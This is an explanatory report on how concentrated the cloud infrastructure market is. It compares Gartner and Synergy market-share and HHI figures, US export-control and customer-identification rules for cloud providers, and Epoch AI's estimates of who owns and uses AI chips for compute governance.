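# The dominance of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM in cloud infrastructure, and what it means for regulation

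## Infrastructure as a service and the question for regulators

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. Instead of buying and housing its own machines, a company can pay for processing power or storage in someone else's data centre, by the hour or on a contract lasting years. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, took 63% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group. They have customers in most of the world, so a rule made in Washington can change what a hospital in Nairobi or a start-up in São Paulo pays, discloses or is allowed to run.

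Artificial intelligence has made governments more interested in cloud infrastructure. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim wrote in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that the computation used to train AI models had grown 55-million-fold since 2010. Most developers cannot practically build and run data centres on that scale, so they rent processing capacity, mostly AI chips. Egan and Heim saw an opening here for the US government, because most of the companies that rent out this capacity are American and already subject to American regulation. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes the cloud as a $600 billion market that is "unregulated and underanalyzed". "Unregulated" is too strong, because although the United States has no general cloud regulator, its export controls restrict which chips a data centre abroad may install and whom it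 may serve with them.

### What the customer rents

The industry sorts cloud services into three layers. A Discourse Magazine newsletter describes infrastructure as the most basic, with platform services above it that give customers tools for managing their data, and finished software such as Slack or Salesforce on top. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) matters most to regulators. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a notice from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposes that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. It defines an IaaS product as one that provides processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources, on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", including operating systems. The customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, while the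 provider keeps control of most of the hardware.

This definition covers free trials, virtual machines (slices of one physical computer shared among customers) and "bare-metal" servers (where one customer has the whole computer). The agency also wanted to include proxy services and domain name resolution, the lookup that turns a web address into a numerical one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini objected in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* that customers use these services for predefined tasks and do not run arbitrary code on them. The law firm has the stronger argument, given the definition's wording.

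A company that sells finished software knows what the application is for because it wrote it. An IaaS provider rents out a machine and the customer brings the software, so the provider knows less about what the software is for.

A hypothetical drug-discovery company in Jakarta wants to train a model on its own chemical data and needs 64 AI chips for six weeks. It opens an account with an American cloud company, picks that company's Malaysian data centre because it is close and has chips free, and chooses a type of machine from a price list. It rents eight servers with eight chips each, installs its own operating system and training software, copies in its data, and pays by the hour until it shuts the machines down. The cloud company supplies the building, power, cooling and chips, and replaces whatever breaks. Export lawyers call this remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network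 from a place other than where they are installed.

Renting across a border in this way is common, and many customers have no alternative. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an Oxford study that counted 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, linked data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips, and they were in just 33 countries. A company in any other country has to rent abroad to get AI chips from one of the providers in the study.

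### Who sells it

The Jakarta company could have gone to several kinds of seller. Hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run very large data centres worldwide. In China, Alibaba and other local firms dominate the market. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are newer and mainly rent out AI chips. National providers, such as OVHcloud in France, sell mostly in their own country or region. European governments that want computing capacity under local control have been keen to support such firms.

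Resellers, which may own no data centre, open an account with a cloud company and sell the capacity on to their own customers. This makes regulation awkward, because the cloud company's customer is the reseller rather than whoever runs the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained in its notice that foreign resellers might not track who their users are, which leaves investigators with nobody to serve a legal demand on.

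Larger cloud providers have several advantages. A data centre is expensive to build before it has any customers, and the software that runs it costs about the same to write whether it manages ten buildings or three hundred. A provider with many customers can use capacity that one customer leaves idle to serve another. Large customers also want data centres on several continents. In 2022 a Synergy analyst quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy Research* said that outside China no other provider could match the three leaders' scale and geographic reach, but that smaller firms could do well if they kept to regional or specialist niches.

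People disagree about whether size also lets the leaders shut out rivals. In a 2019 law-review note, *Cloud Infrastructure-as-a-Service as an Essential Facility*, Kamila Benzina pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell products that run on their infrastructure, which gives them a motive to disadvantage customers who compete with those products. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the US Federal Trade Commission that competition was intense, and that cloud sellers compete with large companies' own IT departments as well as with each other.

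### Where the "four large providers" come from

One version of the concentration claim counts four dominant companies instead of three, with IBM as the fourth. The number has some official standing because the Commerce Department wrote in the January 2024 notice that "the IaaS market is dominated by four large providers". But the Department was not measuring the market. It was estimating how many small businesses its proposed rule would burden, as American agencies must, and it found it hard to tell how many small providers there were. It did not name the four in that passage, and the only basis it gave was "publicly available information".

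The list that includes IBM is older and probably comes from Synergy Research Group. In July 2015, eWeek's *Big Four IaaS Providers Now Own Half the Market* (2015) reported Synergy figures showing that Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google together held 54% of the world market. Synergy's *Amazon Leads; Microsoft, IBM & Google Chase; Others Trail* (2016) also called these companies the "big four". By February 2017, Synergy was describing Amazon as the leader and the other three as chasers, in *Microsoft, Google and IBM Public Cloud Surge* (2017). The grouping then passed into academic work. *A Comparative Taxonomy and Survey of Public Cloud Infrastructure Vendors* (2017) compares the services of exactly these four companies and repeats Synergy's market figures.

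IBM bought SoftLayer, a company that rented out servers, in 2013 and built its cloud from SoftLayer's infrastructure and its own developer platform, Bluemix. IBM's headline cloud revenue in the mid-2010s was $7.7 billion, but much of that came from "hybrid cloud" deals in which customers bought hardware and software. Business Insider's *Amazon's cloud revenue is bigger than its four closest competitors combined* put the part comparable with Amazon's business at $3.8 billion.

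IBM did not keep the position for long. Alibaba doubled its cloud revenue and entered the top five at the end of 2017, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Growth Rate Increases; Amazon, Microsoft & Google all Gain Market Share* (2018). Synergy's *Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba Strengthen their Grip* (2019) lists Alibaba as the fourth leader and places IBM in the following group, after Salesforce. Covering a Federal Trade Commission inquiry in March 2023, Reuters named Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as the companies that dominated the American cloud business. So when Commerce Department officials wrote their sentence in January 2024, they may have meant Alibaba if they were thinking of the world, or Oracle if they were thinking of the United States, and IBM is the least likely of the three.

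### How one country's law reaches another country's customers

Indonesia, Malaysia and the United States each have a claim on the Jakarta company's six weeks of computing. Indonesia has one because the company is based there, and Malaysia has one because the machines are there. The United States has two, one through the company that runs the machines and one through the chips inside them. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides a country's control over AI compute in much the same way, by where the data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips.

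A state's authority to regulate usually depends on location. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place within its borders or has substantial effects there. Governments that worry about foreign control therefore tend to ask for domestic data centres.

A data centre at home may not be enough, because states may also regulate their own nationals abroad, including companies. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how widely this second principle applies. They collected 775 built or planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated only 18% of them, but that these larger projects made up 48% of the total investment. The estimate is rough because the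 team used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, relied on public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024, and could not identify any operator for 36% of the investment. Even so, only a very large error would make the American share unimportant.

How much of this reach a government uses depends on how it drafts its rules. The executive order behind the 2024 proposal defines a "United States person" to include any company organised under American law, along with its foreign branches. A branch is part of the same legal company, whereas a subsidiary is a separate one, usually set up under local law. In an earlier notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the U.S. Department of Commerce asked whether the rules should cover foreign subsidiaries as well. Commenters replied that this would go beyond the order, and the 2024 proposal left foreign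 subsidiaries out of its definition of an American provider. This matters because hyperscalers commonly sell abroad through subsidiaries; Amazon's cloud business contracts with many European customers through one in Luxembourg. If the Jakarta company had signed with a Malaysian subsidiary, its provider would not have counted as American under that definition, whoever owned it.

The drafters took the opposite approach with resellers. American providers would have had to require their foreign resellers to check customers' identities, and to stop supplying any reseller that didn't. A reseller in Jakarta has no direct obligation to the Commerce Department, but it would have had to follow the Department's procedure to keep selling an American provider's services.

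The third route, through the chips, applies regardless of who runs the data centre. American export controls apply to the goods themselves, so a sale between two foreign companies in a foreign country can still need a US licence. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends these controls to renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to stop customers from getting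 around the existing chip restrictions by renting in third countries.

That provision does not target the Jakarta company, assuming it has no parent in one of those countries, but the same rule affects it indirectly. Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. This requirement does not apply to qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the seller reports the transaction. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore stock its Malaysian data centre without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor ordering the same chips cannot. That probably gives the Jakarta customer another reason to rent from the American company, and so to stay within reach of American law through its provider's nationality too.

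None of these claims guarantees control. Several governments can assert authority over the same building. Richardson and colleagues point out that which government prevails depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the countries.

### What regulators need to know

How concentrated the market appears depends on what is counted. Many published figures combine infrastructure and platform services, and a company's share of cloud revenue may differ considerably from its share of AI chips, which is the figure that matters for overseeing AI.

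A provider facing a new obligation can absorb the expense or raise its prices. If it raises them, some of the people who pay will live in countries that had no say in the rule. Customers could also switch providers. When the Commerce Department asked for comments in 2021, some respondents warned that restrictions on accounts would send foreign customers to companies headquartered elsewhere. In a concentrated market, however, those customers may have no alternative provider or may be unable to afford the move.

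It is uncertain whether governments can oversee AI development through cloud providers. The case for doing so owes much to Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which casts these companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They would keep records, verify what developers say about their use of compute, and enforce rules by cutting off access. Some commenters told the Commerce Department that even identity checks, the simplest version, would fail because malicious users are savvy enough to avoid them. Such a scheme is easier to set up when a government has only a few large providers to instruct, but market share has little bearing on the technical question of whether those providers can tell what a customer is doing with 64 rented chips.

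## What revenue figures show about concentration

Most quoted cloud market shares come from two research firms. Gartner publishes yearly figures for public IaaS, which is infrastructure that any paying customer can rent. Synergy Research Group publishes quarterly figures for a wider market. Under the test that American merger officials use, the cloud is highly concentrated by Gartner's figures but not by Synergy's.

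### Gartner's shares for infrastructure alone

The world IaaS market grew from $45.7 billion in 2019 (Gartner, 2021) to $171.8 billion in 2024 (Gartner, 2025). Amazon tripled its revenue over those five years but lost share because Microsoft and Google grew faster. The table shows each company's percentage of worldwide revenue, and its last row shows the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) calculated from the five named companies' shares.

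| | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.6 | 40.8 | 39.0 | 37.7 |
| Microsoft | 17.4 | 19.7 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Google | 5.2 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Alibaba | 8.8 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Huawei | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| All others | 22.1 | 19.8 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| HHI from the five | 2,400 | 2,198 | 2,198 | 2,142 |

The simplest measure of concentration is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms. For these five it rose from 77.9% in 2019 to 82.1% in 2024. But the ratio doesn't show how that share is divided among the firms. It would be 80% for five firms with 16% each, and also for one firm with 76% and four with 1% each.

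The HHI squares each firm's percentage share before adding them up, so one large firm counts for more than several small ones with the same total share. In 2019, Amazon's 44.6% share contributed 1,989 points, Microsoft's 303, Alibaba's 77, Google's 27 and Huawei's 4, for a total of 2,400. In 2024, Amazon contributed 1,421, Microsoft 571, Google 81, Alibaba 52 and Huawei 17, for a total of 2,142.

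The unnamed firms, which held the remaining 17.9% in 2024, also add to the index. If they were hundreds of tiny companies, they would add almost nothing. None can be bigger than fifth-placed Huawei, with 4.1%, so they would add at most about 69 points, which would take four firms with 4.1% each and one with 1.5%. The full index for 2024 therefore lies between 2,142 and about 2,212.

The 2019 figure is less certain because Huawei entered Gartner's top five only in 2020, so at least one unnamed firm was larger than Huawei the year before. If no unnamed firm was larger than Google, the others add at most 110 points, and the index was between 2,400 and 2,510. Even the highest possible figure for 2024 is well below the lowest for 2019.

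The index fell while the leaders' joint share rose because the market moved from one dominant seller towards two and small sellers lost ground. Amazon lost 6.9 percentage points of market share, which lowered the index by 568 points. Microsoft gained almost as much share, 6.5 percentage points, but this added only 268 points because squaring gives more weight to a change in a large share than to the same change in a smaller one. Google's growth added another 54. The five companies together took about four percentage points of the market from everyone else. This raised the concentration ratio but barely affected the index, because the small firms had contributed so little to it.

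Most of the fall in the index for the five came between 2019 and 2020, when it dropped by about 200 points. It was the same in 2023 as in 2020, and then fell another 56 points. The two end points therefore don't establish a steady drift towards competition.

Under their December 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. They presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it would raise the index by more than 100 points. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so on the 2024 figures, Amazon would exceed that limit by buying a company with 1.4% of the market (2 × 37.7 × 1.4 is about 106). The agencies' previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500, which IaaS would not have reached in 2024. Both thresholds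 are for judging proposed mergers, so a company does not violate them by gaining share through sales.

Gartner completed its 2025 figures in April 2026. China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba Cloud's China IaaS share hits 32.8% on AI demand* (2026) cites them in reporting that the world market reached $222.2 billion and that Alibaba's share recovered from 7.2% to 7.7%. Alibaba's gain adds only about 7 points to the index, so whether the index rose or fell depends on Amazon and Microsoft. Synergy's figures suggest another small fall, since they show Amazon's share down two percentage points between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, Microsoft's unchanged and Google's up two.

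### Synergy's wider market

Synergy's figures cover platform services as well as infrastructure, and include managed and hosted private cloud, where a provider runs machines for only one customer. Synergy tracks more than 120 providers, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*.

Spending on this wider market reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each, SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI this year, has 3%, and CoreWeave, Anthropic and Salesforce have 2% each. Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39% over the year, but its share fell by three percentage points.

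The wider definition lowers the HHI considerably. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS' Lead Narrows* lists Synergy's shares for the last quarter of 2024 as Amazon 30%, Microsoft 21%, Google 12%, Alibaba 4% and Oracle 3%. Their squares add up to 1,510. The remaining 30% of the market could add at most 90, because no other firm was larger than Oracle, and rounding in the published shares might move the result by about 60. The HHI would still be below the American threshold of 1,800, which Gartner's market exceeded in the same year.

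Which market to use depends on the purpose. The Commerce Department's proposed identity checks applied to IaaS, so Gartner's narrower market is closer to their scope. A competition authority might prefer Synergy's, because it makes sense to count infrastructure and platform services together if customers buy them together. Gartner's own analyst Sid Nag said in 2021 that the era of buying them separately was "long over".

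The leaders' share is smaller still under a broader definition of the market. CAICT's *云计算产业发展研究报告（2026年）* (2026), an annual review by a Chinese state research institute, includes finished software, which makes up 42% of its total. By this measure, Amazon and Microsoft together had a little over 30% of the world cloud market in 2025. Gartner put their combined share of infrastructure alone at 61.6% in 2024.

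Synergy's shares are also estimates, since companies do not report their revenue in Synergy's categories. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud revenue at $39.3 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which would be 27% of the market if all of it counted. Synergy credits Microsoft with 20%, because the segment also includes products such as licences for server software that customers can run on their own machines. Analysts have to judge how much to exclude, and a different judgement would move Microsoft's share by more than most of the year-to-year changes the trade press reports.

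### Why the big three have 63% in some reports and 67% in others

Synergy Research Group publishes two figures for the combined cloud market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often in the same press release. Its *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) gives them 28%, 20% and 15% of the whole market, or 63% together, and a combined 67% of public cloud. The public cloud figure leaves out hosted private cloud, where the three are weaker and older hosting and IT-services companies do more of the business. For the last quarter of 2025, the two figures were 63% and 68%, according to Synergy's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

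Reporters have confused the two measures. CRN described the 67% as the three companies' share of all enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure, although the individual shares in the same article add up to 63%. It made the same mistake with the 68% two quarters earlier. Rounding causes a smaller discrepancy. Synergy's total for the third quarter of 2025 was 63%, but its published shares of 29%, 20% and 13% add up to 62%.

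Mixing up the two measures can create false trends. Someone who compares 67% in one article with 61% in the next would conclude that the big three lost six percentage points between the second and third quarters of 2026, when they lost two. The two measures also show different changes over a longer period. The three companies had 72% of public cloud in the third quarter of 2022, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy*, so they have lost about five percentage points there. Their share of the whole market rose from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025, then fell back to 61% a year later. These series start at different dates, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have since entered Synergy's rankings, so neither is good evidence of a long-run trend.

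### Who is fourth

IBM does not rank fourth in any recent count of cloud infrastructure. At the end of 2025, CRN listed it at about 2% of the market as measured by Synergy Research Group, level with Huawei, Tencent and Salesforce. By the third quarter of 2026, Haranas placed it among a dozen companies at around 1%, including Akamai, Baidu and SAP. In November 2025, Synergy described IBM's revenue as essentially static after a change of strategy, in a market that had grown by more than half in two years.

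IBM looks more important in broader counts. CAICT's review groups it with Google and Oracle as one of the world's three fastest-growing large cloud companies and credits its work in hybrid cloud, which joins a customer's own machines to rented ones. But a company can do well in hybrid cloud without renting out much computing capacity. CBINEWS's *Gartner发布2026云AI基础设施魔力象限* (2026), a Chinese trade outlet's account of a Gartner review of AI cloud providers, reports Gartner's view that IBM lacks the computing scale to train large foundation models. IBM is therefore one of the less useful firms for a government to instruct if it wants to oversee such training through cloud companies.

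Gartner still ranked Alibaba fourth in IaaS for 2025. Synergy moved Oracle ahead of Alibaba during 2026, but both companies' market shares round to 4%, so the order could easily change back.

The difference matters more than it appears from those numbers. If the fourth firm is American, the US government has authority over every leading provider because they are all American. If it is Alibaba, a customer whom the three American leaders turn away can go to the next-largest seller, which is not under US authority in the same way. Gartner's top-five figure of 82.1% is also misleading as a measure of American reach, because 11.3 percentage points of it belong to Alibaba and Huawei. The three American companies had 70.6%.

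Alibaba is an imperfect substitute, though. The same Gartner review warns that customers in some regulated industries may face legal obstacles if they store data on a cloud that a Chinese company owns and runs. American export controls also limit the chips that Alibaba can buy. The legal obstacles might rule out Alibaba for a bank, and the chip limits might rule it out for an AI developer, but a retailer moving its website there would notice neither problem.

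### Regional differences

World totals combine two rather separate markets, China and everywhere else. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40 Amazon Still Increases its Share* (2017) reported that the leading companies ranked in a similar order in every region except China. Local internet and telecom companies lead there. The largest, Alibaba, increased its share of Chinese IaaS from 30.1% in 2024 to 32.8% in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch, and its revenue in the country grew by 34%. Rules that bind American providers therefore affect Chinese customers much less than customers elsewhere.

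The market outside China looks more concentrated than the global market. More than 90% of Huawei's IaaS revenue in 2020 came from Greater China, and Alibaba's business is also centred there. Removing both companies from Gartner's 2024 table raises Amazon's share to 42.6%, Microsoft's to 27.0% and Google's to 10.2%. These three shares alone give an HHI of about 2,650, which would exceed even the older American threshold of 2,500. The calculation is crude because it excludes Alibaba's sales abroad, which makes the result too high, and includes other Chinese companies' domestic sales, which makes it too low.

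Alibaba has a sizeable business in South-East Asia. According to Gartner's 2025 figures, reported by TechNode Global, it was second by revenue in Indonesia and Malaysia and third in Singapore, where its revenue more than doubled in a year. A company in Jakarta can therefore buy at least ordinary computing from a large non-American provider, both at home and in Malaysia. A customer in a country where Alibaba hardly operates would have to look much further down the rankings for a non-American provider.

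Europe has no cloud provider comparable to Alibaba. Synergy estimated in July 2025 that European providers held about 15% of the European market, down from 29% in 2017, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70%. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had roughly 2% each. European providers had stopped losing share by 2022, so their revenue was rising quickly along with the market. Even so, if an American rule made the three leaders more expensive, local firms would have to grow several times over to serve all of the leaders' European customers.

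The figures also give a rough idea of how much foreign customers depend on American companies in general. The United States made up 44% of world cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy figures that the Russian site ServerNews reported. The American companies with at least 2% of the market had a combined share of about 74%. Even if all American spending had gone to those companies, the other 30 percentage points would have come from the 56 that customers elsewhere spent. At least about half of all cloud spending outside the United States, including China's, therefore goes to American companies.

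### What revenue cannot measure

A company might hold 38% of a market because it is cheaper than its rivals or because its customers cannot afford to leave. Its revenue would look the same either way, so market shares alone cannot establish market power.

Revenue figures are also a poor guide to who controls AI chips, because most IaaS revenue still comes from ordinary computing. Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on infrastructure designed for AI will grow by 96% in 2026 to $42 billion, which implies about $21 billion in 2025, or roughly a tenth of that year's IaaS market. A company could lead the other nine tenths and own few AI chips. In early 2026, neoclouds had 5% of the whole cloud market measured by Synergy Research Group but a substantially larger share of its AI segments, according to *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026).

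Price differences also make revenue an imperfect measure of how much computing each company supplies. Gartner's review found that CoreWeave rents out AI chips for less than the hyperscalers charge. If so, CoreWeave's 2% of revenue understates its share of the computing supplied. Some spending may also be counted twice. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google and sells access to models it runs there, so part of what a customer pays Anthropic can also count as Amazon's revenue. A regulator's order to Amazon or Google could therefore affect Anthropic's customers, although Synergy lists Anthropic as a separate provider.

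Much computing produces no cloud revenue. Meta trains AI models in its own data centres, and Google uses its machines for its own search engine as well as for cloud customers. Banks and governments often keep private systems that a supplier installs on their premises. In China, customers spent 145.2 billion yuan (about $20 billion) on hybrid and private cloud in 2025, and Huawei had the largest share, according to figures from the research firm IDC, reported by Sina. Gartner's public IaaS table excludes such private systems, so it understates how much Chinese computing runs on Huawei's equipment.

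## Who owns and rents out AI chips

Meta owned more than a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but it does not appear in the cloud revenue rankings because it had no cloud business. Synergy Research Group listed OpenAI among the fastest-growing second-tier cloud providers in the last quarter of 2025 because it sells access to its models, although it owned almost none of the chips they run on.

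This difference matters for compute governance, which means overseeing AI by tracking, restricting or setting conditions on access to compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes three ways governments might use it: seeing who is developing AI, directing resources towards beneficial projects, and enforcing restrictions on irresponsible or malicious development. All three need the cooperation of the company running the chips, which can count how many a customer is using and switch them off. If a government ordered OpenAI to drop a customer, the customer would lose OpenAI's models but could still rent chips elsewhere and train its own model.

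### How many chips each company owns

No public register of AI chips exists, so researchers have to infer who owns them. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with Google alone owning about a quarter, and that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. A later Epoch AI analysis puts the five American companies' share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch does not list IBM by name among the owners, and the fourth American cloud company by chips owned is Oracle.

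Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The seventh generation of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, has a peak speed about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, and Google owned about 5 million. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training models, where raw processing speed is usually the limit.

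Epoch AI's *Methodology* first estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold, mainly from Nvidia's revenue and chip prices, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, lately about half, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them buys. They estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres made up 88% of that revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought little besides data-centre products, so Epoch gives it about 21% of data-centre sales. Hyperscalers pay 5–10% less per server than smaller cloud companies, so Epoch adds 3–6% to their chip counts.

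Epoch then repeats the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. For Google that range is 4.3 to 5.9 million, or 21% to 29% of the world total if that total is right.

Some of the inputs are judgement calls. For example, Epoch raised the estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure implied that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom. The change is sensible, but other analysts might have chosen a different number.

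The method does well where it can be checked. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, publishes the power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch used this to estimate that the company had about 497,000 chips running at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned $4.93 billion during the year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. But CoreWeave does little except rent out AI chips and discloses a lot about them, so its chip count is much easier to estimate than Amazon's or Google's.

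Epoch's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates separately at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Counting the high estimate would raise China's share from about 5% to about 13%. The American companies' share would stay at 71%, because the world total already includes these chips under unidentified owners. The Chinese figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as TikTok's owner ByteDance does from Oracle. The US licensing rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals.

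All these estimates describe the end of 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled during that year. If it tripled again in 2026, two thirds of today's compute was added after Epoch's count, and the shares may have changed a lot. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers were already growing faster than its sales to the five hyperscalers.

### Own use, laboratories and everyone else

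A rule for cloud providers covers only the chips they rent out. The largest owners also use chips to develop their own AI models and to run products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the relative size of these uses "quite unclear".

Google has disclosed the most about who uses its AI chips. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes businesses' use of Gemini, the models made by Google's own laboratory, DeepMind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind's models take about 35% of Google Cloud's share (range 20% to 61%). That would leave about a third of Google's AI chips (range a fifth to two fifths) for outside customers running their own work. Meta used essentially all of its chips itself, perhaps half of them to recommend posts and advertisements.

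Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide were running at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes three months. Of those 16 million, Google, Meta and xAI used about 4.6 million (29%) for their own purposes, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented about 2.9 million (18%).

The remaining 8.5 million or so include all the chips that cloud companies rented to the public, such as the Jakarta company's 64, but also those owned by Chinese companies, those owned by businesses that buy their own machines, and those Microsoft and Amazon used internally. The public therefore rented at most about half of the world's working AI chips, and probably much less. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million chips were running, and the two laboratories' share rises to about 24%.

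### Where the leading laboratories get their compute

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The table gives these estimates in millions of H100 equivalents, with 90% ranges, and lists each developer's main sources of chips.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
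| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google; CoreWeave and SpaceX from 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta; some rented capacity |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

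The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it starts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to its investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year might explain the gap.

Much of this capacity is at a few very large sites. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about two fifths of all the computing capacity Anthropic used. Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had about 510,000 by March 2026. A government could easily find out who the main customer is at either site.

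Both laboratories have since added suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with Anthropic. It agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site. A single provider would now find it harder to stop either laboratory's work by cutting off access. But all of these suppliers are American, so the US government could still instruct them all.

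Cloud companies also rent from each other. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and sublets it to its own customers. CoreWeave's two largest customers accounted for 45% and 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI respectively. If CoreWeave had to identify its customers, it would list Microsoft for nearly half of its revenue, and only Microsoft would know who was using those chips. The Commerce Department's worry about foreign resellers applies here too, although Microsoft is far easier to serve with a legal demand than they are.

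Renting chips may become less common among the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered investing in their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. A rule written for companies that rent out chips would not cover a developer that runs its own.

### The growth of neoclouds

CoreWeave had 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later. By the end of 2025 it owned about 520,000, including some that still needed a data centre with enough power. Because the newer chips are much faster, these came to about 852,000 H100 equivalents, or 4% of the world total. CoreWeave's revenue passed $1.5 billion a quarter in late 2025, which put it in Synergy's top ten cloud providers for the first time.

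Growth estimates for the rest of the sector depend on how analysts define it. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) reports neocloud revenue of $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, more than triple the figure a year earlier, and over $25 billion for the whole year. Synergy expects growth of 58% a year, which would bring annual revenue to about $250 billion in 2030. Gartner predicts that neoclouds will have 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market in 2030, or about $53 billion.

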